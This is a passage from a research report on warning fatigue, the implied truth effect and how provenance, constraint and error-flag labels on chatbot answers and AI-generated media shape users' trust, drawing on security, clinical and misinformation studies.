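| Highlighting uncertain words | Fell in some tests | Tended to rise | No general improvement |
| Reasoning without a stated answer | Fell | Tended to rise | No general improvement |
| Stated accuracy rate | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
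| Explanations adapted to trust | Fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high | Fell from 65% to 44% when trust was low | 0.17 to 0.32 |
| Forced pause when trust is high | Fell | Not measured | Improved |
| Origin label | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Warning of persuasive intent | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Notice of a lean against the reader's party | Not measured | Rose | Not measured |

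## Do people stop noticing labels they see often?

People probably do stop noticing a label if it always looks the same and seldom matters. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment in which the share of risky phone apps that people refused to install after a warning fell from 87% to 55%. But most people turn back when a web browser warns them that a site is dangerous. Hardly any studies have followed chatbot users long enough to show which pattern applies to them, so the best evidence comes from computer security and medicine.

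### Four problems with one name

People use "warning fatigue" for at least four problems, which need different remedies.

Sometimes people never notice the label, as with most of those who were shown Twitter's small grey tags. Researchers measure noticing by tracking people's eyes or by asking what they saw, but memory is unreliable. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested notices on a persuasive chatbot, 29.5% of the people who were shown no AI label reported seeing one.

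Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Researchers measure it by showing people the same notice many times and recording whether they look at it or obey it less. They also check whether some of the response returns after a break, as expected with habituation.

Distrust learned from false alarms is more deliberate than no longer noticing warnings. Someone may read every warning and still ignore it because the last twenty were wrong, and a night's rest gives them no reason to change their mind. The cleanest way to measure this distrust is to vary how often the warnings are right while keeping their number the same.

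Spillover happens when people who have learned to ignore one notice also ignore another that looks like it. To test for it, researchers get people used to a message and then change its text. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which only 14% of people immediately recognised that a familiar dialog box had new content. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by a factor of three. A provenance label might therefore go unread from the start if it appears in the same place and the same grey type as a chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes.

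### Security warnings, day after day

Habituation starts very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

Vance and colleagues followed the decline for longer. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days while the researchers also tracked their eyes. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds at a time, including 40 security warnings that appeared four times each. Half of the warnings never changed, while the other half were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance varied by turning red, gaining a symbol, wobbling or growing. The researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day to help distinguish habituation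 from tiredness.

People's eyes rested on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, people lost about 0.76 of these fixations over a day's four showings and regained 0.37, or about half, by the next session. The brain scans also showed recovery on days two to four but not on day five, though the trend across days wasn't statistically significant.

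People who look less at a warning may still recognise it at a glance and do the right thing. The three-week experiment tested this with 102 students. Every weekday, they installed and ranked three Android apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or selling their browsing data. The students saw fewer than five permission notices a day, and about a third of the notices were risky.

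Both groups of students began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. Changing the warnings' design prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app. For a student whose refusal rate had fallen to 55%, that would mean a return to about 73%. This estimate is shaky, because it is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that a break can't make things worse. Changing the design seems to have worked by slowing the decline, as it made no detectable difference to how much people recovered, in this experiment or in the scanner.

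Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some of the decline could be due to distrust of the warnings instead of habituation. Vance and colleagues reply that students who saw changing warnings also faced no consequences, yet their decline was much smaller. This is a good argument that habituation was the main cause of the difference between the groups, but it doesn't explain the 11-point decline among students who saw changing warnings.

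### Warnings that people still obey

From results like these, and from a series of gloomy laboratory studies, many security experts concluded that people click through everything. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against 25.4 million warnings that real users of Chrome and Firefox saw in the spring and early summer of 2013. These are the shares of warnings that users clicked through:

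| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be posing as another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings turned most people back. The figures come from users who had agreed to share data with the browser's maker, and Akhawe and Felt suspect these users are, if anything, less cautious than average.

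Two differences may help explain the exception. Warnings about harmful software and stolen passwords were almost always right, but identity warnings often appeared on harmless sites whose certificate, the file that proves who runs a site, was badly configured. Chrome also repeated the identity warning on every visit, while Firefox by default stopped showing it for a site once the user had accepted that site.

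Chrome users clicked through identity warnings for the most common error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which were much rarer, they clicked through 57% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. The pattern is consistent with habituation, but users may instead have learned, correctly, that the common error was usually harmless. We can't tell which explanation is right because the study didn't track individuals over time.

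Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people's browsing history affects whether they heed Chrome's warning about harmful software. That suggests users weigh a warning against what they already know about a site.

Design also affected how people responded to warnings. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

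All these warnings fill the whole window and block people until they respond. People can ignore a line of text under a chatbot's answer, so the browser figures are probably an upper limit on how well such a line could work.

### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns clinicians when, for example, two drugs may interact badly. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

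Overriding an alert can be the right decision, since a doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. Such figures therefore don't prove fatigue, though people often cite them as proof. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of alert fatigue. Only five studies examined what happened to patients.

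In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined what leads clinicians to override alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder for the same patient within a year.

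These comparisons are between clinicians, so other differences between them could explain the results. Ignoring repeated reminders may also be sensible. After a clinician had overridden a reminder once, the chance of overriding it again was 88%, perhaps only because they had already made up their mind.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation over time. They tracked six reminders from the month they were introduced, and only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That one was for the flu vaccine, which many patients had probably received elsewhere by late in the season. But the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If habituation to those had carried over to the new reminders, clinicians would have ignored the new ones from the start, and the data would have shown no decline.

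In a randomised study that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians received alerts to refer patients to a clinical trial. Their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

False alarms can lead people to turn alarms off, not just respond to them less often. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. In 30 of them, the effects were mainly negative, and some staff had turned the alarms off.

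### Labels on posts and chatbot answers

Very few studies seem to have followed the same people through repeated exposure to labels on misinformation or AI-written text. The NewsGuard experiment described earlier ran for weeks, but it measured people's beliefs and browsing, not whether they looked at the shields less over time.

At least one relevant field study covers chatbots. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude a browser extension that sent each answer to a second AI model, which checked it for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid the results for one week and showed them under the answer for another, with the doubtful passages highlighted.

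In the second week, the extension flagged 43.9% of answers. That was about five per person per day, close to the number of notices in the app store experiment. Users asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the flags were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet 44 of the 45 users said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms.

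The study can't show whether people stopped noticing the flags, because it compares one whole week with another. Participants could also earn up to $40 extra for giving feedback on the flags, which gave them a reason to keep looking that ordinary users wouldn't have.

Todkar attributes the weak effect of AI disclaimers to habituation, but the evidence comes from 52 people who each rated about ten short texts in a single survey. Detecting habituation requires showing people a label more than once. Showing it many times in an hour can reveal a decline in attention, but not how much attention returns overnight or where the decline stops.

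Nearly all the results in earlier sections, including the finding that warnings halved a chatbot's influence, came from people seeing a label or warning for the first time. The effects could be a good deal smaller by the hundredth conversation.

### How often would a warning be right?

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. If every answer carries a warning, 95% of the warnings will appear on correct answers, and users will soon learn that the warning doesn't help them identify the wrong ones.

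A more selective system might catch 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flag 10% of the right ones. It would flag 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, or 13.5% of all answers. About 70% of those flags would still be false alarms, because right answers are so much more common.

A stricter system might catch only half of the wrong answers but flag just 2% of the right ones:

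| Out of 1,000 answers | Answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged (of 50) | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on everything | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Selective system | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| Strict system | 44 | 25 | 57% |

Each step down the table makes flags more believable but leaves more errors unflagged. The selective system flags 1.6 times as many wrong answers as the strict one, so the strict system prevents more mistakes if people heed its flags more than 1.6 times as often. If they heeded 60% of the strict system's flags and 20% of the selective system's, the strict system would stop 15 errors and the selective system 8.

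Better models make this harder. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the selective system would flag 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones, so about 7% of its flags would be justified. To get back to 30%, it would have to flag fewer than 2% of right answers.

Real systems may do no better than these invented ones. Before their study, Elangovan and colleagues tested their flagging model on 100 conversations they had labelled themselves. The model agreed with them on whether a conversation contained a problem 75% of the time, and an independent person agreed with them 71% of the time. When people disagree that often about what deserves a flag, users will see false alarms however good the software is.

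An origin label is true of every answer, so it can't be a false alarm in the same sense. But readers who see it on a hundred recipes can learn to treat it as irrelevant. If the label appeared only on topics sensitive to the government of the model's home country, it would be relevant to a far larger share of the answers that carried it.

### What might keep people looking

The strongest case is for showing labels only where they are relevant, because this reduces both repetition and false alarms. Akhawe and Felt recommend limiting the number of warnings, and the clinical data support this. Users of the chatbot extension rated 80% of flags about relying on a chatbot for health or legal advice as helpful, but only 42% of flags about a chatbot presenting itself as human.

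Direct evidence that removing irrelevant alerts restores attention is weaker than it seems. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. But the rate could fall that much without pharmacists paying any more attention. If they overrode 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital retired 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. Some hospitals also rank alerts by severity. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, the evidence for this comes from single-site studies that showed it was feasible.

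Changing a label's appearance has the best experimental support, based on the 21-point difference after three weeks in the app store. But those students saw about five notices a day, and a busy chatbot user might see fifty. New colours and movement also don't reduce false alarms, and they could make people more annoyed by a warning they have good reason to ignore. Provenance labels are also harder to vary because people need to recognise them as the same label each time.

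Requiring people to click before they can dismiss a warning doesn't reliably make them heed it. Chrome's warning about harmful software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet more people clicked through Chrome's. In Firefox's three-click identity warning, 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. Their comparison wasn't randomised, and the browsers differed in other ways.

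Typing might take more thought than clicking. *AI Watchdog (2026)* compares warnings about manipulative chatbots with and without a written response. The study takes 30 to 40 minutes and accepts responses as short as a single letter, so it can't show whether typing becomes as automatic as clicking.

A forced five-second pause on each of 1,000 answers adds 83 minutes of waiting. Pausing only on the 135 answers that the selective system flags adds about 11 minutes, and pausing only on the strict system's 44 adds under 4. The wait per wrong answer flagged is 100 seconds if every answer has a pause, 17 seconds with the selective system and 9 seconds with the strict one. A pause is therefore reasonable for a few risky answers but hard to defend for all 1,000.

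There is little evidence that putting a label before the answer helps. Todkar's participants rated on a five-point scale how much a disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.26 when the disclaimer came before the text and 3.23 when it came after in ordinary type, with no significant difference between placements. People who saw no disclaimer averaged 3.12, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

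Browser warnings appear before the page, but they also block it, which may be why they work. An early warning can also come at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians describe dismissing alerts that appear as they open a patient's chart, because they opened it to do something else. Someone waiting for a chatbot's answer may dismiss an early label for the same reason.

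## What do labels on some answers do to trust in the rest?

Labels on some items can make people trust the unlabelled items a little more. Part of that extra trust is justified, because once a checker has marked some of the errors, the remaining items are more reliable. The extra trust does harm when people think the checker catches more than it does. General warnings, which don't identify the bad items, can lower trust in accurate content. The evidence comes from news headlines and images, and no published experiment seems to have tested either effect with origin or constraint labels on chatbots.

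### What a missing label tells you

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a labeller flags half of the wrong ones and nothing else. That leaves 90 unlabelled answers, of which 80 are right. Their accuracy is 88.9%, up from 80% for the original hundred, so a reader should trust them somewhat more. How much more depends on what share of the errors the reader thinks the labeller catches:

| Share of errors the reader thinks are labelled | Accuracy the reader expects from unlabelled answers |
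|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 10% | 81.6% |
| 50% (the true share) | 88.9% |
| 90% | 97.6% |

The reader in the last row expects about two errors among the 90 unlabelled answers, but there are ten.

Whether that matters depends on how the reader decides which answers to look up. Someone who looks up any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong would have looked up all 100 without labels. If they know the labeller's real coverage, they will still look up the 90 unlabelled answers and find the ten errors. If they think the labeller catches 90% of errors, they will look up none of the 90 and miss all ten. They will have done much less work than they would have without labels, but they will be left with more mistakes.

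### The original experiments

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named the effect in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They began with a mathematical model of a reader who isn't sure whether fact-checkers have looked at a headline. A missing warning could mean that nobody has checked the headline or that someone has checked it and found it true. As long as the second is possible, the reader should believe the headline a little more than if warnings didn't exist.

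In the summer of 2017, in the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no warnings. The rest saw the notice Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the ratings of the headlines that carried it by 0.032. It raised the ratings of the other headlines by 0.011, about a third as much, with similar increases for true and false ones.

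Readers had reason to trust the headlines without a notice somewhat more, because two-thirds of them were true, compared with half of all the headlines. On average, their trust probably rose less than it should have. But 21.5% of those asked drew too strong a conclusion, thinking that headlines without a notice had been checked and verified.

The second experiment used a much more visible warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. These are the shares of headlines that people would have considered sharing:

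| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, the unstamped false ones gained 6.4 percentage points. Adding "TRUE" stamps turned that gain into a slight loss, roughly as the model predicted. Headlines that passed a check now carried a stamp too, so readers had no reason to trust an unstamped headline more.

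Sharing isn't the same as believing, but the gap in sharing between true and false headlines is a version of discernment. The table's figures give a gap of 11 points without stamps, 23 with "FALSE" stamps and 26 with both kinds. So the stamps helped people overall, despite the implied truth effect.

The stamps helped so much partly because they covered three-quarters of the false headlines, which no platform is likely to manage. Pennycook and colleagues warn that if fewer than a third of false headlines carry a warning, the warnings could increase belief in false news on average. The break-even point is about a third on the second experiment's percentages and nearer a quarter on the first experiment's estimates. It is lower for discernment, the gap in belief between true and false headlines, because people also believe true headlines more when some false ones are stamped. On the second experiment's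 figures, stamps would still widen that gap if they covered more than about 14% of false headlines. These thresholds assume that the effect stays the same size as coverage falls, but it would probably shrink if people realised that most headlines go unchecked.

Delays in labeling make coverage worse. In 2017, Facebook took more than three days to add its notice to a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, according to a leaked email that Pennycook and colleagues cite. Until then, the story circulated without a notice alongside stories that had one.

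### Does explaining the policy remove the effect?

Later papers can make this question seem settled. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes the implied truth effect as surviving an explanation of the labelling policy. This description is incomplete but accurate. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues found the effect even after telling everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and telling the group with only "FALSE" stamps that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or true.

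But every group that saw the stamps also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explaining the policy made the effect smaller. Even a good explanation shouldn't have removed the effect. Stamping 12 of the 16 false headlines left 20 unstamped, of which 16 were true, so someone who understood the policy perfectly would have trusted the unstamped headlines more.

Although the instructions had said otherwise, 38.3% of that group said afterwards that they thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Only 16.0% thought so in the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps. Seeing those stamps apparently made the policy clearer than reading about it did.

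### Tests that found little or nothing

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, ran a similar experiment in May 2017 with 2,994 Americans. Most participants rated six false headlines and three true ones, and in some groups four of the false headlines carried a tag reading "Disputed" or "Rated false". Belief in the two untagged false headlines rose by an estimated 0.02 points on a four-point scale with the "Disputed" tag and 0.04 with "Rated false", but neither effect was significant.

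This doesn't contradict Pennycook and colleagues, whose first experiment found a rise equivalent to about 0.03 points on the same scale. Clayton and colleagues say they lacked the precision to detect an effect that small. For the "Disputed" tag, their 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to +0.11, which includes no effect and an effect three times as large as the one Pennycook and colleagues found.

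Betzer's team also found no implied truth effect in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*. Ten of the 16 tweets in that experiment came from independent outlets, and three of those ten were false. People who were shown state-media tags on the other six tweets rated these ten no differently. Most participants hadn't noticed the tags, so they couldn't have drawn conclusions from a tag's absence. The researchers also showed the tweets one at a time and didn't let people change earlier answers, partly to keep a tag on one tweet from affecting another.

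Even readers who notice a state-media tag might learn little from it about other outlets. A "FALSE" stamp shows that someone is checking claims, so an unstamped claim may have passed a check. A state-media tag identifies who funds an outlet without showing that anyone has checked its claims, so readers could infer at most that untagged outlets are independent of governments.

The differences between these studies may come more from label visibility and sample size than from any real disagreement. The effect was largest with a red stamp across the picture, small with Facebook's discreet notice, and undetectable with a grey tag that few people saw.

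### When warnings lower trust in accurate content

Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning that some articles were misleading, with tips for spotting them. The warning was modelled on one that Facebook had put at the top of people's feeds. It lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12. The difference between those figures wasn't significant, but there is no sign that the warning helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

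One proposed explanation is the "tainted truth" effect from research on eyewitnesses. Witnesses warned that they may have picked up false information sometimes overcorrect and reject details they really saw. A reader who learns that the feed contains fakes, but not which items are fake, may likewise trust everything in it less.

One of their results fits this explanation. When some headlines also carried a "Rated false" tag, the general warning no longer lowered belief in true headlines (the estimated effect was +0.02), perhaps because the tags gave people specific headlines to suspect. But this result could be due to chance, since Clayton and colleagues tested several combinations and the corresponding result for "Disputed" tags wasn't significant.

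*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because they couldn't tell them apart. It also cites a review of 67 papers which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. If that is right, a label that makes people slightly more trusting of unlabelled content may sometimes correct excessive doubt.

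Labeling some items may raise or lower trust in the others. People who see a label learn that the set contains fakes, so they have reason to doubt everything in it, but the label also suggests which items are fake and so gives them some reason to trust the rest. A general warning gives people only the reason for doubt. The net effect of a specific label should depend on how suspicious people already were.

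### Labels on AI-made content

Mitrevska and colleagues describe a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles. Humans wrote all the profiles, but Jakesch and colleagues attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles, which Jakesch and colleagues called the Replicant Effect. This suggests that introducing labels could itself cause suspicion, by revealing a mixture where people had assumed all the text came from the same kind of source.

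Most people online may now suspect AI use even without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI-made image. Many who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made. People who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated the outlet lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect it. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about where the image came from.

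Where suspicion is already this common, labelling AI images may reassure people about the unlabelled images more than it alarms them. Two studies found that trust in the unlabelled images rose.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025. Six posts had real photographs and six had images made or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Because of the labels, people's belief that the pictured event had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations for labelled images and rose by about a fifth as much for unlabelled ones. The study may understate the rise, because posts appeared in random order and some people judged several unlabelled images before seeing any label.

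Some of that gain was also justified, because six of the nine unlabelled images were real, compared with six of all 12. But the three unlabelled fakes could gain along with the real photographs.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two much larger experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 people in total. Labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in the labelled posts, including those whose claims were true.

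An authentic image can still mislead, however, as when a real photograph of a flood illustrates a false story about where the flood happened. Höltervennhoff and colleagues varied authenticity and truth separately by showing 1,354 people in the US and the EU posts that combined a real or AI-made image with a true or false claim. A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image. For the last group, the researchers deliberately made a third of the labels wrong, leaving some AI images unlabelled and labelling some real ones.

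People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but worse at rejecting false claims with real photographs. They were also less willing to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, which the labels were supposed to help them do. Their score on a standard measure of this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, by a rough calculation a loss of about 0.02 in discernment. The fall is only just significant (p = 0.046).

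The likely reason is that people used a label about how an image was made to judge whether the claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two ways this could have made false claims with real photographs more believable. People may have assumed that the platform labels everything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as cropping. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

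People relied on the labels even though many didn't think they were complete. In the group where every AI image carried a label, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without one. The question may have suggested that answer, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who doubt a label will ignore it.

Some tests of AI labels found no spillover. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention that Altay and Gilardi found none when they labelled headlines as AI-generated. The label Wang and colleagues tested also didn't make people more worried about misinformation in general. Images may work differently from text. Mitrevska and colleagues argue that when people can't tell an AI-made face from a real one, the label is their only clue, so they can't catch a wrong label.

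### What this predicts for origin and constraint labels

If a country required origin labels only on foreign models, its citizens might come to see domestic models as neutral. American models have slants too, but an American who often saw the label "Model made by a company in China" could take its absence from an American chatbot's answers to mean that they have no slant.

This is a prediction, and there are reasons to think the effect would be weak. Headlines appear in a feed beside other headlines, some of them labelled, but many people use one chatbot and would rarely see a label on another's answers. Someone who has never seen an origin label can't infer anything from its absence. The effect seems more likely in products that show several models side by side, or after a labelling law has been widely publicised.

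Missing labels could mislead people more directly. When the Committee to Protect Journalists checked YouTube's notices in 2018, it found that 18 of 37 state-funded outlets had none, which is close to the coverage in this section's opening example. A viewer who trusted YouTube to label every state-funded outlet would have taken all 18 for independent broadcasters. An American product built on a Chinese model could benefit from the same kind of mistake if its seller didn't mention the model.

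Constraint labels that rely on honest disclosure have a worse problem, because each disclosure makes the assistants that hide their constraints look more trustworthy. If 40 of 100 shopping assistants take commissions and none are labelled, a shopper should think any one of them 60% likely to be commission-free. If 30 of the 40 disclose, 60 of the 70 unlabelled assistants are commission-free, so each of the ten that don't disclose looks 86% likely to be. If 38 disclose, that figure rises to 97% for the remaining two. Cheats therefore gain more from breaking the rule as compliance improves, so enforcement can't be relaxed.

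Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups anticipated this and were especially critical of systems that rely on people to label their own AI images, since people who want to deceive won't do it. The survey offers some support, because false claims with AI images did better in the group where only some of those images were labeled than in the group where all of them were. But that comparison shows only that evading the label avoids its penalty, not that evaders did better than they would have if no images had been labeled.

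Chatbots that flag doubtful answers most closely resemble the headline experiments, because users would see flagged and unflagged answers in the same conversation. Flagging more answers would miss fewer errors, but the extra false alarms could cause warning fatigue. The strict system described in the previous section raises few false alarms but leaves 25 errors among 956 unflagged answers. The selective one raises many more false alarms but leaves only 10 errors among 865 unflagged answers. If a constraint label appears only on politically sensitive topics, its absence elsewhere could likewise reassure people about other topics that the model's rules affect.

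A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show half the participants origin labels on foreign chatbots, then give everyone the same unlabelled domestic chatbot and compare how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

### Remedies

Labelling every model would remove the contrast between labelled and unlabelled ones. This suits origin labels better than warnings, because "Made in the US" and "Made in China" remain different when both are compulsory, whereas a warning on every answer can't help anyone choose between them. It would also make a missing label suspicious. If every carton of eggs must carry a country of origin, a carton without one stands out, and a seller with something to hide has to lie instead of staying silent. But people may stop reading a label they see everywhere, and a false label could be more convincing than none.

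A company could instead state its coverage, with a line such as "We catch about half of this model's errors on medical questions". This addresses the harm most directly, since it comes from people overestimating coverage. But people may misunderstand the statement, as 38.3% did with Pennycook and colleagues' explanation. The company also has to know the figure. It could estimate how many errors its software misses by having experts check a random sample of unflagged answers. Hidden commissions are harder to sample, because the firms that conceal them won't cooperate.

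Positive marks have the best experimental support, since "TRUE" stamps eliminated the implied truth effect. Mitrevska and colleagues make a case for labelling human-made content as well as AI content, and YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose metadata confirms it. However, positive marks can put good unmarked content at a disadvantage. In the second headline experiment, people would have shared 40.9% of true headlines when there were no stamps, but only 35.2% of unstamped true headlines when others carried "TRUE". For AI models, this would probably hurt small developers who can't afford an outside audit, however good their answers are. A positive mark can also mislead people if it certifies something other than accuracy. "Captured with a camera" is true of a real photograph with a false caption, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people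 confused the credibility of the content with the credibility of the notice about its origin.
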